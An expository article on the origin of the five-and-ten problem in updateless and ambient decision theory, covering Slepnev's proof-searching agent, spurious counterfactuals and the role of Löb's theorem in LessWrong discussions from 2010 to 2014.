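# The origin of the five-and-ten problem in updateless and ambient decision theory

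## How did the agents of Wei Dai, Nesov and Slepnev choose an action?

The five-and-ten problem, in decision theory and mathematical logic, concerns an agent that must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, cares only about money, and decides by proving theorems about what each choice would bring. Such an agent can take the $5 because of a valid proof. The problem arose from discussions between about 2010 and 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, and on a related mailing list for decision theory. Participants wanted to express what it means to choose the best action as a computer program, and the problem appeared in the programs they wrote.

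In the textbook picture, an agent has a function from actions to payoffs, so it can choose the larger bill by evaluating each action and picking the one with the highest payoff. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to playing a video game, where the player is outside the game and can treat it as a function from button presses to images. A program that runs inside the world it reasons about has no such function. Instead, it has a description of the world that includes the program itself.

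If this program is deterministic and can read its own code, it might work out that it will take the $10. The description of the world then contains no event in which it takes the $5, so it can't be used to look up what would have happened if it had. Demski and Garrabrant point out that probability theory does not help either. The probability of a payoff given that the program takes the $5 is the probability of both together divided by the probability of taking the $5. For a program that knows it will not take the $5, that is zero divided by zero.

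Some notation makes the puzzle precise. Action 1 takes the $5 and action 2 takes the $10. The agent program A() returns the number of the chosen action. The world program U() runs the agent and returns the utility obtained, here the number of dollars:

- if A() = 1, U() returns 5;
- if A() = 2, U() returns 10.

Neither program has any input, and A() can read the source code of both.

### The logic behind the agents

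A formal system is a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further sentences. One common rule lets you derive "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". For example, from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet", a computer can derive "the street is wet" without knowing anything about rain. A proof is a list of such steps, and a program can check each of them.

Peano arithmetic is the standard formal system for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to its successor, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. To prove that 2 + 1 = 3, for instance, you can use the fact that 1 is the successor of 0, which makes 2 + 1 the successor of 2 + 0. Since 2 + 0 is 2, 2 + 1 is the successor of 2, which is 3. Numbers can encode programs and the steps of their execution, so Peano arithmetic can express and prove sentences such as "U() returns 10".

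A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Adding the axiom "7 is even" to Peano arithmetic makes it unsound. Consistency is a weaker condition. A consistent system never proves both a sentence and its negation, but it may still prove something false.

The agents below compare actions using material implications. In ordinary speech, "if P then Q" suggests some connection between P and Q. The material implication, written P ⇒ Q, claims only that we do not have P true and Q false. It is therefore true whenever P is false, so "if 7 is even, then the moon is made of cheese" counts as a true sentence. If A() in fact returns 2, then "A()=1 ⇒ U()=5" is true, but so is "A()=1 ⇒ U()=1,000,000", and the agent cannot work out what the $5 bill is worth just from which implications are true. The main question is why comparing actions this way still works as often as it does.

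### From timeless to updateless decision theory

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, published the first explicit algorithm of this kind on LessWrong in August 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010). He claimed credit only for the formalization, which built on Vladimir Nesov's idea of "ambient control". Nesov's idea built on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which built on Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

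Under timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out, and so the output of every copy and simulation of that computation. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, explained the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Mars display knows what the Venus display shows, although neither machine affects the other. Yudkowsky concluded that a diagram of causes and effects needs an extra node for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. An agent's diagram has a similar node for its own decision. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the node to that action and follows the arrows. Yudkowsky granted that the theory was visibly incomplete on how to draw such diagrams, in particular when one computation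 reasons about another without simulating it exactly.

Wei Dai had put forward an alternative earlier that month, partly because there seemed little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. The proposal in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) dispenses with the diagram. The agent is a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return some output Y. It asks what follows logically from S returning Y on input X. Any program that calls S with that input will receive Y. A program that calls some other routine, written differently but always giving the same output as S, will receive Y too. The agent cares about how a certain set of programs runs, and the physical universe can be one of them. For each candidate Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the possible execution histories E of those programs, and it returns the Y with the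 highest expected utility:

Σ P_Y(E) × utility(E), summed over the histories E.

For the two bills, P_1 should assign probability 1 to the history that ends with 5, and P_2 should assign probability 1 to the history that ends with 10. Dai said that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would supply these distributions but did not explain how, and listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

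The later term "updateless" means that the agent chooses without first revising its probabilities in light of X. Dai's example is a coin toss known as counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100. On heads, someone asks it to hand the money over. On tails, a predictor pays it $10,000 if it would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates has nothing left to gain by paying. Dai's agent pays, because it weighs both runs of the program. If the predictor is accurate, paying leaves $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves $100 either way. The choice between $5 and $10 involves no observation, so updatelessness plays no part in it. That choice depends on the other half of Dai's proposal, the appeal to logical consequences.

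### Controlling a program that has no inputs

In September 2010, a month after Slepnev's post, Nesov asked what an agent of this kind actually controls. He observed in *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) that the world program U() is a constant. Its calls to A() are not inputs, because A() has no inputs either and one can replace each call with A()'s code. The result is a single program with no input to vary, so its code fixes its output.

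Nesov argued that it still makes sense to speak of control because an agent's output can be fixed without the agent being able to infer it. The agent can derive new logical facts from those it knows, but it usually cannot derive statements about its own decision, such as "A()=2". Unusually for logical statements, the agent can make these true. So it can suppose that A()=2, derive that U()=10, and then make both true by returning 2. Nesov called this ambient control, and the theory of it ambient decision theory, because the agent acts on the world from every place where its decision has logical consequences, and must discover where those places are.

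This is also why Nesov did not want the problem statement to specify how the outcome depends on the action. His example was a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a further $1,000 behind. The same point holds for the two bills. Suppose a cashier always lays out the $5 but lays out the $10 only if a predictor program, agent2(), returns 2, and suppose agent2() always returns the same number as A() but shares none of its code. An agent that scans this world for its own code finds one call to A() and takes the predictor's answer as given. If it guesses that the answer is 1, then reaching for the $10 gets it nothing, so the $5 looks better. But because the two programs always return the same number, the only possible payoffs are 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2.

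This mistake is more tempting when the problem statement passes the action to the world program as an explicit parameter, because the parameter then looks like the only thing that depends on the agent. Nesov's remedy was to substitute the parameter into the world program, discard the record of where it went, and have the agent work out all the dependencies afresh. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov went further and said that the world program need not contain the agent's code at all, as long as the agent can prove that some routine in the world gives the same output as its own code.

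What the agent looks for when it works out the dependencies is a statement that would justify an action. Nesov called such a statement a moral argument. For the two bills it is

[A()=1 ⇒ U()=5] and [A()=2 ⇒ U()=10].

An agent that proves this has reason to take action 2. At most one of the two premises can be true, so at least one of the implications is vacuously true and gives no information about the world. The implication for the action the agent takes is not vacuous, and by taking that action the agent also determines the outcome. The agent acts on a moral argument because the programmer wrote A() that way; the formal system does not require it.

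### Slepnev's algorithm

Where Dai had a mathematical intuition, Slepnev put a search for proofs. A forerunner appears in Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), which describes two programs that read each other's code and go through all proofs up to some enormous but finite size. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that both return the same answer. Those programs did not compare payoffs. The August algorithm does, and it is short:

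1. Go through all proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, up to a maximum length fixed in advance.
2. Whenever a proof establishes a statement of the form "A()=a ⇒ U()=u", for some action a and utility u, record the pair.
3. When the search is over, find the largest u on record and return the action a that goes with it.

In the world of the two bills, the search soon finds a proof of "A()=1 ⇒ U()=5", because the code of U() returns 5 when A()=1. The same reasoning with A()=2 yields "A()=2 ⇒ U()=10". Both proofs are natural in that they rely on what the world program does with the action and don't require examining the code of A(). When the search reaches its limit, the agent compares 5 with 10 and returns 2, so the world program returns 10.

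If the search finds nothing, the algorithm doesn't select an action. When a reader asked about this case, Slepnev suggested that the agent might act at random or return zero.

Another objection in the same discussion was that the agent could more simply replace each call to A() with 1, run the world, do the same with 2, and keep the better result. Slepnev conceded that the proof search adds little for a world this simple. It helps when the world calls a different program that provably gives the same answer, as with Nesov's predictor, because the agent cannot then find all the relevant calls by looking for its own code. Slepnev's aim was conceptual. The algorithm shows that a deterministic program with complete access to its own code can still consider several actions and choose among them. He did not intend it for practical use, and it works only in worlds where the outcome depends solely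 on what the agent returns. If the world program inspects the agent's code or times its run, it can penalize any given design, and no general method will do well.

### Why the agent does not prove nonsense

Since the agent never takes action 1, every statement of the form "A()=1 ⇒ U()=u" is true. What stops the agent from proving that the $5 bill is worth a million?

Slepnev's answer starts from the statement that wins the comparison, "A()=a ⇒ U()=u". The agent returns a, which makes the premise true. If the formal system is sound, the conclusion must also be true, and the agent gets u. In the case of the two bills, the agent has found the natural proof that action 2 yields 10, so the winning u is at least 10. U() returns 10 only for action 2 and never returns more, so the agent takes the $10. If the agent found a proof that action 1 yields a million, it would take action 1 and receive $5,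 so the system would have proved something false and would not be sound.

The second part of the argument concerns the action that the agent rejects. Suppose that the system proves two different utilities for action 1:

1. It proves "A()=1 ⇒ U()=5" and also "A()=1 ⇒ U()=7".
2. U() cannot return both 5 and 7, so the system can prove that A() does not return 1.
3. A false premise implies anything, so the system can now prove "A()=1 ⇒ U()=u" for any u whatever, a million included.
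4. The agent finds one of these proofs, sees the largest utility on its list, and returns 1.
5. The system had proved that A() does not return 1. It is unsound.

A sound system therefore gives each action a single utility, and the consequences of every action look to the agent like a coherent possible world, although all but one of these worlds are impossible. For the 2010 agent, the system would be inconsistent as well as unsound. That agent is an ordinary program that halts, so Peano arithmetic can trace its run and prove that it returns 1, which contradicts step 2. Slepnev's later agent consults a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program stops. Peano arithmetic cannot in general trace such a run, so Slepnev (2011) corrected "inconsistent" to "unsound" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* after a reader's comment. The later agent also has the behaviour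 in step 4 as an explicit instruction, the chicken rule, to take any action that the system proves it will not take.

The commenters under Slepnev's post thought the agent could not use this reasoning itself to conclude that it will take action 2 and so refute action 1. To predict its own choice, the agent would have to prove that its search won't find a more attractive promise for action 1. The argument above rules out such a promise by assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent). An observer who trusts Peano arithmetic can therefore use the argument to predict what the agent will do, but the agent cannot, because it is limited to proofs in that system.

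The argument depends on the length limit in two ways. First, the natural proof for the better action has to fit within it. If U() went through a very long calculation before returning 10, a short limit might cut off that proof and leave the agent with only the 5 for action 1, which it would then take. Second, the later part of the argument needs some spare room. A refutation of action 1 consists of the two conflicting proofs plus a few more lines, and the agent has to reach the inflated utility in step 3 before its search ends. If one of the conflicting proofs is nearly as long as the limit allows, there may be no room for the rest, and the agent can be left with proofs of two different utilities for the same rejected action. This does no harm when the limit is generous and the natural proofs are easy, as in the world of the two bills. But the world program doesn't specify how large the limit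 must be, which is why Slepnev later described it as a "magic constant".

The argument also guarantees less about the rejected action than about the action the agent takes. Soundness ensures that the utility proved for the action taken is correct. For the rejected action, the argument shows only that the agent will not prove two different utilities, which does not rule out its proving a single false-looking one. In the two-bill world this does not happen, because the agent first finds the natural proof of "A()=1 ⇒ U()=5". Benja Fallenstein, another contributor to the discussions, saw that an agent that searches for proofs differently could prove the false-looking utility instead, as Slepnev acknowledged in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012).

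## What did the five-and-ten problem first mean?

Contributors to these discussions described several ways an agent could end up with the smaller bill, and they did not agree at first on which one was the five-and-ten problem. In one case, the agent's beliefs are almost perfectly accurate.

### Accurate probabilities and a bad choice

A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the August 2010 post with Slepnev's algorithm, considered replacing the proof search with a function that assigns a probability to any logical statement, much like Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine. The agent would call this function for each combination of an action and a utility, then take the action with the highest expected utility. You might judge the function by how much probability it gives to false statements. The commenter had once thought this could work, but then found an "evil" function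 that passes the test and still misleads the agent.

For the two bills, suppose that the only possible utilities are 1, 5 and 10. The evil function might give these probabilities to the implications from each action to each utility:

| | U()=1 | U()=5 | U()=10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A()=1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 5.05 |
| A()=2 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 1.09 |

The agent compares 5.05 with 1.09 and takes the $5. We can now score the function by checking which statements are true. "A()=1 ⇒ U()=5" is true, since the agent took action 1 and got 5. "A()=2 ⇒ U()=1" is also true, because its premise is false. The only false statement to which the function gave any probability is "A()=1 ⇒ U()=10", at 1%.

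An honest function does no better on this test. If it puts the bottom row's 99% on U()=10 instead and leaves 1% on U()=1, the agent takes the $10. The only false statement with nonzero probability is then "A()=2 ⇒ U()=1", again at 1%. Each function is accurate about the world that results from trusting it, so an accuracy score cannot distinguish them. With the comment's own numbers, the agent loses 995 out of a possible 1,000 by trusting the evil function.

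One commenter concluded that a mathematical intuition could be both entirely truthful and evil, because true statements need not be provable. "A()=2 ⇒ U()=10" follows from the code of U() whatever the agent does, whereas "A()=2 ⇒ U()=1" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. This suggests an agent should rely on proofs. The commenter did not expect Slepnev's proof-searching agent to make the same mistake, except in worlds so complicated that the proofs become too long.

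### Silly and serious counterfactuals

Proofs turned out to give less protection than this, as Slepnev explained in December 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Once an agent in a deterministic universe takes one action, the statement that taking another would have made Santa appear is true if read as a material implication. Slepnev called such statements "silly" counterfactuals, as opposed to the "serious" ones an agent needs. If the universe is computable, the silly ones are also provable. A formal system can trace the agent's run, prove that A() does not return 2, and then derive any utility at all for action 2.

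Suppose an agent has no length limit on its proofs and stops as soon as it has one utility for each action. It finds the natural proof of "A()=1 ⇒ U()=5". Before it reaches the one for the $10, it finds a proof of "A()=2 ⇒ U()=0". It stops, compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. That decision makes "A()=2" false, so the silly counterfactual is true and the system has proved nothing false. The agent accepted only what it could prove, but it made the same mistake as the agent with the evil probability function.

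The 2010 algorithm avoids this in simple worlds because it keeps searching after it finds the first utility, so a low utility for taking the $10 doesn't affect its choice once it finds the natural proof. But Slepnev saw a bigger difficulty in the fact that nobody could define exactly what makes a counterfactual silly.

A commenter proposed two definitions of a silly implication. Under one, "if P then Q" is silly when the system has a proof of "not P" or of Q that is shorter than any proof of the implication. This fits the example, since the low figure for the $10 comes from a proof that the agent doesn't take it. The reply was that someone could tamper with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the test would then give the wrong answer.

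The other proposal was to count a counterfactual as serious if the system can prove it without using any information about the agent's code. "A()=2 ⇒ U()=10" passes when U() calls A() explicitly. However, the agent does not always receive a world program that separates it from everything else. In the world with the cashier and the predictor, it has to examine its own code to find that the predictor's answer always matches its own. The commenter suggested the test only as a sufficient condition, and it leaves such cases undecided.

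### Drescher's version

The name appeared in the same month in *So You Want to Save the World*, a list of open research problems by Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Muehlhauser (2011) wrote that timeless decision theory still had bugs, "for example the '5-and-10 problem'". He referred readers to Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, for a description, and noted that Drescher did not use the example of $5 and $10. Muehlhauser treated the name as already in use, but it is unclear who coined it or when.

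Drescher's text dates from 2009, and Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, quoted it at length. It describes an agent that picks whichever action implies, by its own inferences, the facts it likes best. The available actions are A1, A2 and so on, and each is worth its own number. The agent considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it considers A6:

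1. Suppose I choose A6.
2. I maximize utility, and I know that another action is worth 7.
3. So if I choose A6, it must be worth at least 7.

But A6 is worth 6. Drescher thought the inference was sound, and concluded that such an agent will often contradict itself unless something restricts what it may infer from a hypothetical choice.

This was Yudkowsky's reason for building timeless decision theory on a diagram of causes and effects. In the case of the two bills, the agent's preferences and its way of reasoning come before the decision in the diagram. When the agent sets the decision to action 1, it cuts the arrows leading into the decision. It recalculates the payment, $5, but draws no conclusion about what led to the decision. If you saw a money-maximizer take the $5, you might well infer that the $5 was worth more. Under the theory, the agent cannot make that inference about its own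 hypothetical choice.

Drescher agreed that timeless decision theory does not make the mistake. He meant the example only to show that any theory of hypothetical actions has to specify what to hold fixed. Muehlhauser's list attributed the problem to a theory that both Yudkowsky and Drescher thought was immune to it. The problem fits Dai's proposal better, because an agent that only works out what follows logically from its output has no causal graph in which to cut arrows.

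Drescher's own remedy was to let the agent choose which facts to ignore. It would try leaving out various facts, such as "I maximize money", see which omission led to the best result, and repeat this until the choice no longer changed. Yudkowsky objected that the agent needs some decision theory to judge which omission is best, and that starting with different theories may lead to different answers.

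### Armstrong's version and the correction

In the comments under Muehlhauser's list, the name acquired a second explanation. Muehlhauser quoted one by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and added that some people thought Drescher's was more accurate. The fullest statement of this second argument is in the wiki entry LessWrong's *5-and-10*. It concerns an agent that looks for implications from its actions to utilities and takes the action with the highest utility:

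1. $10 is worth more than $5, so I will never choose the $5.
2. "I choose the $5" is therefore false.
3. A false statement implies anything, so "I choose the $5" implies a utility as high as you like.
4. I should choose the $5.

Another commenter replied that this was a different problem, and that Slepnev had just resolved it in the halting-oracle post. In the real five-and-ten problem, the commenter said, the agent reasons as follows: suppose I choose the $5; I optimize money, so the $5 must be more money than the $10; therefore I should choose the $5. This is Drescher's argument with the two bills in place of A6 and A7, except that the agent now acts on the conclusion.

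Both arguments start from the agent's confidence that it chooses well, and taking the $5 proves that confidence wrong. The premise that fails is "I will never choose the $5" in Armstrong's version and "I optimize money" in the corrected one. The two arguments are also closer than the dispute suggests. Read as a material implication, "if I choose the $5, then $5 is more than $10" has a false conclusion, so it can be true only if the agent doesn't choose the $5. A logician who derived it would reject the supposition that the agent chooses the $5, which gives Armstrong's second step. The money-optimizer keeps that supposition and concludes that $5 is more than $10.

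An exchange under Slepnev's 2010 post shows what happens when you give a formal system the premise that the agent chooses well. One commenter tried to write the whole decision as three axioms. For the two bills, they are:

1. A=1 or A=2.
2. Either A=1 and U=5, or A=2 and U=10.
3. If "A=a ⇒ U=u" and "A=b ⇒ U=v" are true and u is greater than v, then A is not b.

The axioms seem to work at first, but a reply pointed out that they contradict each other. Axiom 2 gives 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, axiom 3 rules out action 1, and axiom 1 leaves action 2. Since A=1 is now false, "A=1 ⇒ U=11" is true. Because 11 is more than 10, axiom 3 rules out action 2 as well, and no action is left.

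The reply recommended keeping the rules that connect arguments to actions out of the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. An observer may assume axiom 3 to check that the agent is doing well, but the agent must not assume it. The axiom is a problem because it refers to true implications, and every implication from a rejected action is true. Slepnev's agent acts only on implications it has proved.

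### Which mistake can a proof-based agent make?

An agent whose formal system is sound cannot make either mistake as worded. Both arguments end with the agent taking the $5 because of an inflated value for the $5, but a sound system never proves an inflated value for the action the agent takes. The correction, which cited a lemma from Slepnev's halting-oracle post, could therefore call Armstrong's problem resolved.

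The mistake that remains possible is to undervalue the $10. Suppose the agent finds a proof that it will take the $5. "A()=2 ⇒ U()=0" follows, so the $10 looks worthless and the agent takes the $5, as the proof predicted. A commenter under the halting-oracle post described the same sequence for Newcomb's problem, where a proof that the agent will take both boxes leads it to take both. This reasoning still uses Armstrong's step from a false premise to an arbitrary utility, but applies it to the action the agent rejects, so nothing that happens afterwards exposes the mistake.

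This leaves open how a system could prove that the agent will take the $5 before anything has led the agent to do so. Some commenters on Muehlhauser's list already suspected a connection with Löb's theorem. One compared Armstrong's argument to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a prisoner argues flawlessly that the hanging can't come as a surprise and is then surprised by it. That commenter also asked whether a way around Löb's theorem would also be a way around the five-and-ten problem. Someone replied "very likely yes" but did not yet know of one.

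### How the name settled

The correction did not settle what the term meant. An early text in the wiki's edit history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, gives only Armstrong's version, with "five-and-ten problem" and "heavy ghost problem" as two names for it. A later edit added the money-optimizer. The current LessWrong entry includes both and uses "heavy ghost problem" only for the argument from a false premise. According to the entry, whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it is allowed to deduce about itself.

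Researchers came to use the name for the problem of an agent undervaluing the $10. In a note from a MIRI workshop, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) used it for a weakness of Slepnev's system. In the example, the agent proves that taking the $5 yields 5 and that taking the $10 yields 1. It then takes the $5, which makes the implication about the $10 vacuously true.

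Fallenstein traced the weakness to the comparison between actions. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had designed an agent that acts only after proving that its action achieves a fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7. It needs a proof only about the action it takes, and because its proof system is sound, that proof is correct. Given the choice between the two bills, this agent can only take the $10.

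Fallenstein showed that the problem comes back even for realistic agents, which can rarely prove that an action is the best one available. Suppose an agent has a default action and abandons it only if it can prove that some alternative yields more. If the default is to take the $10, the agent has to prove a utility for taking the $10 before it can compare. A proof that the $10 yields only 1 makes the $5 look like an improvement, so the agent switches, and taking the $10 becomes the action it did not take.

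## How does Löb's theorem make the spurious proof valid?

Löb's theorem explains how a system could prove that the agent will take the $5 even though the world program gives the agent no reason to prefer the smaller bill. The theorem is about sentences that refer to their own provability.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel studied a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "I am not provable", and showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove it, which makes it true. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite sentence, "I am provable". Martin Löb answered three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, with a result that covers any sentence C:

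If Peano arithmetic proves "if C is provable, then C", then Peano arithmetic proves C.

Henkin's sentence is equivalent to the statement that it is provable in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves that if the sentence is provable, then it holds. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic also proves the sentence itself, which is therefore true.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if C is provable, then C" only if it already proves C. This is surprising because Peano arithmetic is sound, so the implication is true for every C. The theorem generalizes a result of Gödel's. When C is "0 = 1", the implication amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

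*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, illustrates the theorem's proof, which uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then C". Such a sentence exists because numbers can encode sentences, including sentences that refer to themselves.

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then C" is provable too, because L is equivalent to it.
2. Whenever a sentence is provable, Peano arithmetic can check the proof, so it also proves that the sentence is provable. In this case it proves "L is provable". Together with step 1, this gives a proof of C.
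3. So if L is provable, C is provable. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself.
4. By assumption, Peano arithmetic proves "if C is provable, then C". Combined with step 3, this gives "if L is provable, then C".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so Peano arithmetic has now proved L.
6. It therefore proves "L is provable", and by step 4 it proves C.

Löb's theorem requires a proof of "if C is provable, then C". The guide ends with a puzzle about a common misreading, that the implication only has to be true. If C has no proof, the implication is vacuously true, so every unprovable statement would be true, including 2 = 1. Under this reading, the proof fails at step 6, which needs a proof of L. If we only assume the implication, step 5 derives L from that assumption, which doesn't show that L is provable. To apply the theorem to an agent, we therefore have to show that the system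 can prove the implication.

### Slepnev's construction

Nesov and a commenter called orthonormal had asked for a formal version of Fallenstein's worry about spurious proofs. Slepnev supplied one on 25 March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. In his example, the agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid.

In Slepnev's first draft, the agent A received a proof P as input, and P had to prove something about what A does when given P. This can't work, because P would have to contain a complete copy of itself plus some further text. Slepnev therefore added a program Q that generates the proof. A statement can refer to Q's output by quoting Q's code, which is much shorter than the proof. The programs are:

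- U() returns 5 if A(Q()) = 1, and 10 otherwise.
- A(P) checks whether P is a valid proof that some action a is best, meaning a proof of "A(Q())=a ⇒ U()=u, and A(Q())≠a ⇒ U()≤u" for some utility u. If it is, A returns a. If not, A decides in some other way.
- Q() goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of the statement X, and returns it.

X is the statement "A(Q())=1 ⇒ U()=5, and A(Q())≠1 ⇒ U()≤5". In words, action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5. Q and X refer to each other through the same technique that lets a program print its own code.

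It looks as though Q should search forever, since the $10 is plainly worth more than 5. But consider what would happen if a proof existed:

1. Suppose X is provable. Q goes through all proofs, so it finds a proof of X and returns it.
2. A checks the proof and returns 1.
3. U returns 5, so the first half of X is true.
4. The premise of the second half, A(Q())≠1, is false, so the second half is vacuously true.
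5. Therefore, if X is provable, X is true. This follows from the code of the three programs, so the formal system can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. Q finds the proof and the agent takes the $5.

Usually, inferring "X" from "X is provable" requires assuming that the proof system is sound. Here that assumption is unnecessary, because A is programmed to respond to any proof of X with an action that makes X true.

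### Why the system is still sound

One commenter wondered whether this meant that the system could prove false statements, then withdrew the comment after noticing that the agent makes the second half of X true just by returning 1. As a material implication, X rules out only the situation in which the agent takes another action and gets more than 5, and that situation does not occur. X does not deny that the $10 is worth more than the $5, although it seems to.

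The system can also prove the natural statement "A(Q())=2 ⇒ U()=10, and A(Q())≠2 ⇒ U()≤10", which follows from the code of U. This does not contradict X. If the agent took action 2, the payoff would be at most 5 by X and exactly 10 by the natural statement, so together they imply that the agent does not take action 2, which is true. Each statement would justify a different action under A's rule, and the agent takes the $5 because Q gives it a proof of X.

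If Q instead searched for a proof of the natural statement, it would find one and A would take the $10. The statement corresponding to X would then be false, so a sound system could not prove it.

### What makes Q dangerous

Nesov argued in the comments that the design fails because Q accepts only a spurious moral argument, passing over natural ones, and the agent acts on whatever Q finds. Nesov called this "motivated skepticism". An ordinary search accepts any proof that answers the question, so it can stop at a natural one. Q keeps searching until it finds a spurious one, and because the agent will act on that proof, Löb's theorem guarantees that one exists.

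Slepnev concluded that an updateless agent can't use just any source of valid mathematical arguments, since valid arguments can lead it to choose arbitrary actions. Q is slow because it has to enumerate proofs, and Slepnev asked whether a program could write the deceptive proof directly by following the steps of Löb's theorem. The commenter gRR sketched a program that would join a proof of "if Q returns a valid proof of X, then X", a proof that Q does return one, and X itself.

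This can happen without a maliciously designed Q. Slepnev imagined adding a long calculation to U before it returns 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best has to follow that calculation, so it becomes longer, while the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore it and stays about the same length. A programmer might reasonably have the agent start with actions that are likely to have short proofs. The agent would then look for a proof that action 1 is best before considering action 2, and would take action 1 if it found one, much as with Q.

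Such a search can also lead the agent to the right action through a spurious proof. If U returned 0 after the long calculation, the $5 would be the better choice, but the agent might take it without working out what the other action yields.

### Can a world program fool an ordinary search?

In Slepnev's example, the fault lies in the agent's own source of proofs. Orthonormal considered an agent that goes through proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best, and asked whether someone could write the world program, U, so that this agent finds a particular spurious proof first. Orthonormal asked the same about an agent with a halting oracle. Slepnev did not know the answer to either question.

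gRR tried several times to write such a world. In the first attempt, U searches for a proof of the spurious statement up to some large length, and gRR argued that both U and the agent would find one. Slepnev objected that Löb's theorem doesn't apply. To use it, you have to prove "if the statement is provable, then it is true", and this depends on the agent taking the $5 when a proof exists. But the agent might find a proof of something else earlier and take the $10.

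Slepnev contrasted this with programs that cooperate by Löb's theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a current example, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, because a proof that they both cooperate would make them both cooperate. Each copy searches for a proof of only one statement, so no other proof can stop the search early.

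In the next version, gRR had U also search for competing arguments. If U first found a proof that action a is best and yields u, it would return u − 1 for that action and u + 1 for any other, making the proved statement false. A sound proof system can't prove a false statement, so U should find no competing argument. Slepnev replied that the agent can't use this reasoning because it can't assume that its own proof system is sound or even consistent.

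gRR then had U complete its search for the spurious statement before looking for anything else. This does make the statement provable, but only because U pays 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 once it has found the proof. The $5 really is the better choice in that world, whatever agent is choosing, and gRR recognized that this didn't answer orthonormal's question.

Another version had U search for proofs in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. gRR's argument relied on the claim that if action 1 is best in the sense of these implications, no other action can be. Slepnev gave a counterexample in which the agent takes action 2 and gets 0. Then "action 2 yields 0, and any other action yields at most 0" is true, but so is "action 1 yields 1, and any other action yields less than 1".

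### Agents that know their search order

A failure occurs even without a malicious searcher if the agent knows enough about the order of its own search. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, analysed an agent with a list of possible utilities for each action. For each action in turn, the agent goes down the list, uses a halting oracle to check whether "A()=a ⇒ U()=u" is provable, and records the first u for which it is. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

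The agent always records either the correct utility for an action or the first one on its list. If an incorrect utility is provable for an action, it contradicts the correct one, so every utility is provable and the oracle returns "yes" for the first one the agent tries.

Suppose the list for the $5 starts with 5 and the list for the $10 starts with 0:

1. Suppose the system proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. Then "A()=2 ⇒ U()=0" is provable, and the agent records 0 for the $10.
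2. It records 5 for the $5, because 5 is both the correct utility and the first on the list.
3. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
4. So if the system proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, then the agent doesn't take the $10. The system can prove this implication, because the order of the lists is part of the agent's code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves that the agent does not take the $10. The agent records 0 for it and takes the $5.

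The system must be able to prove that the agent would find the proof of "A()=2 ⇒ U()=0" before any proof that gives the $10 a different utility. The existence of the proof is not enough, because if this kind of reasoning worked regardless of the order, the system could equally prove that the agent takes the $10, and it would be inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen also proved a general rule that predicts what these agents do. With the two bills, ignoring ties, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first utility it tests for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first utility it tests for the $5. If it first tests 0 for the $5 and 1 for the $10, it takes the $10, but only after proving that it won't take the $5 and recording a spurious utility of 0 for it.

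The only order that guarantees the best result in every world of this kind starts each list with the highest possible utility. A proof that the agent won't take some action would then make that action look as good as possible, which has an effect similar to that of the chicken rule. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein described such an agent, which tests outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is testing.

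This protects the agent when it reasons about itself, but not when it applies the same method to another program. For example, if the choice also includes a $1 bill, the agent might want to know the best action for a program that always takes the $1. If the agent tests the $5 before the $10, it can prove that taking the $5 yields 10, because the program never takes the $5. It then wrongly reports taking the $5 as the best action.

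### An agent that does the searching itself

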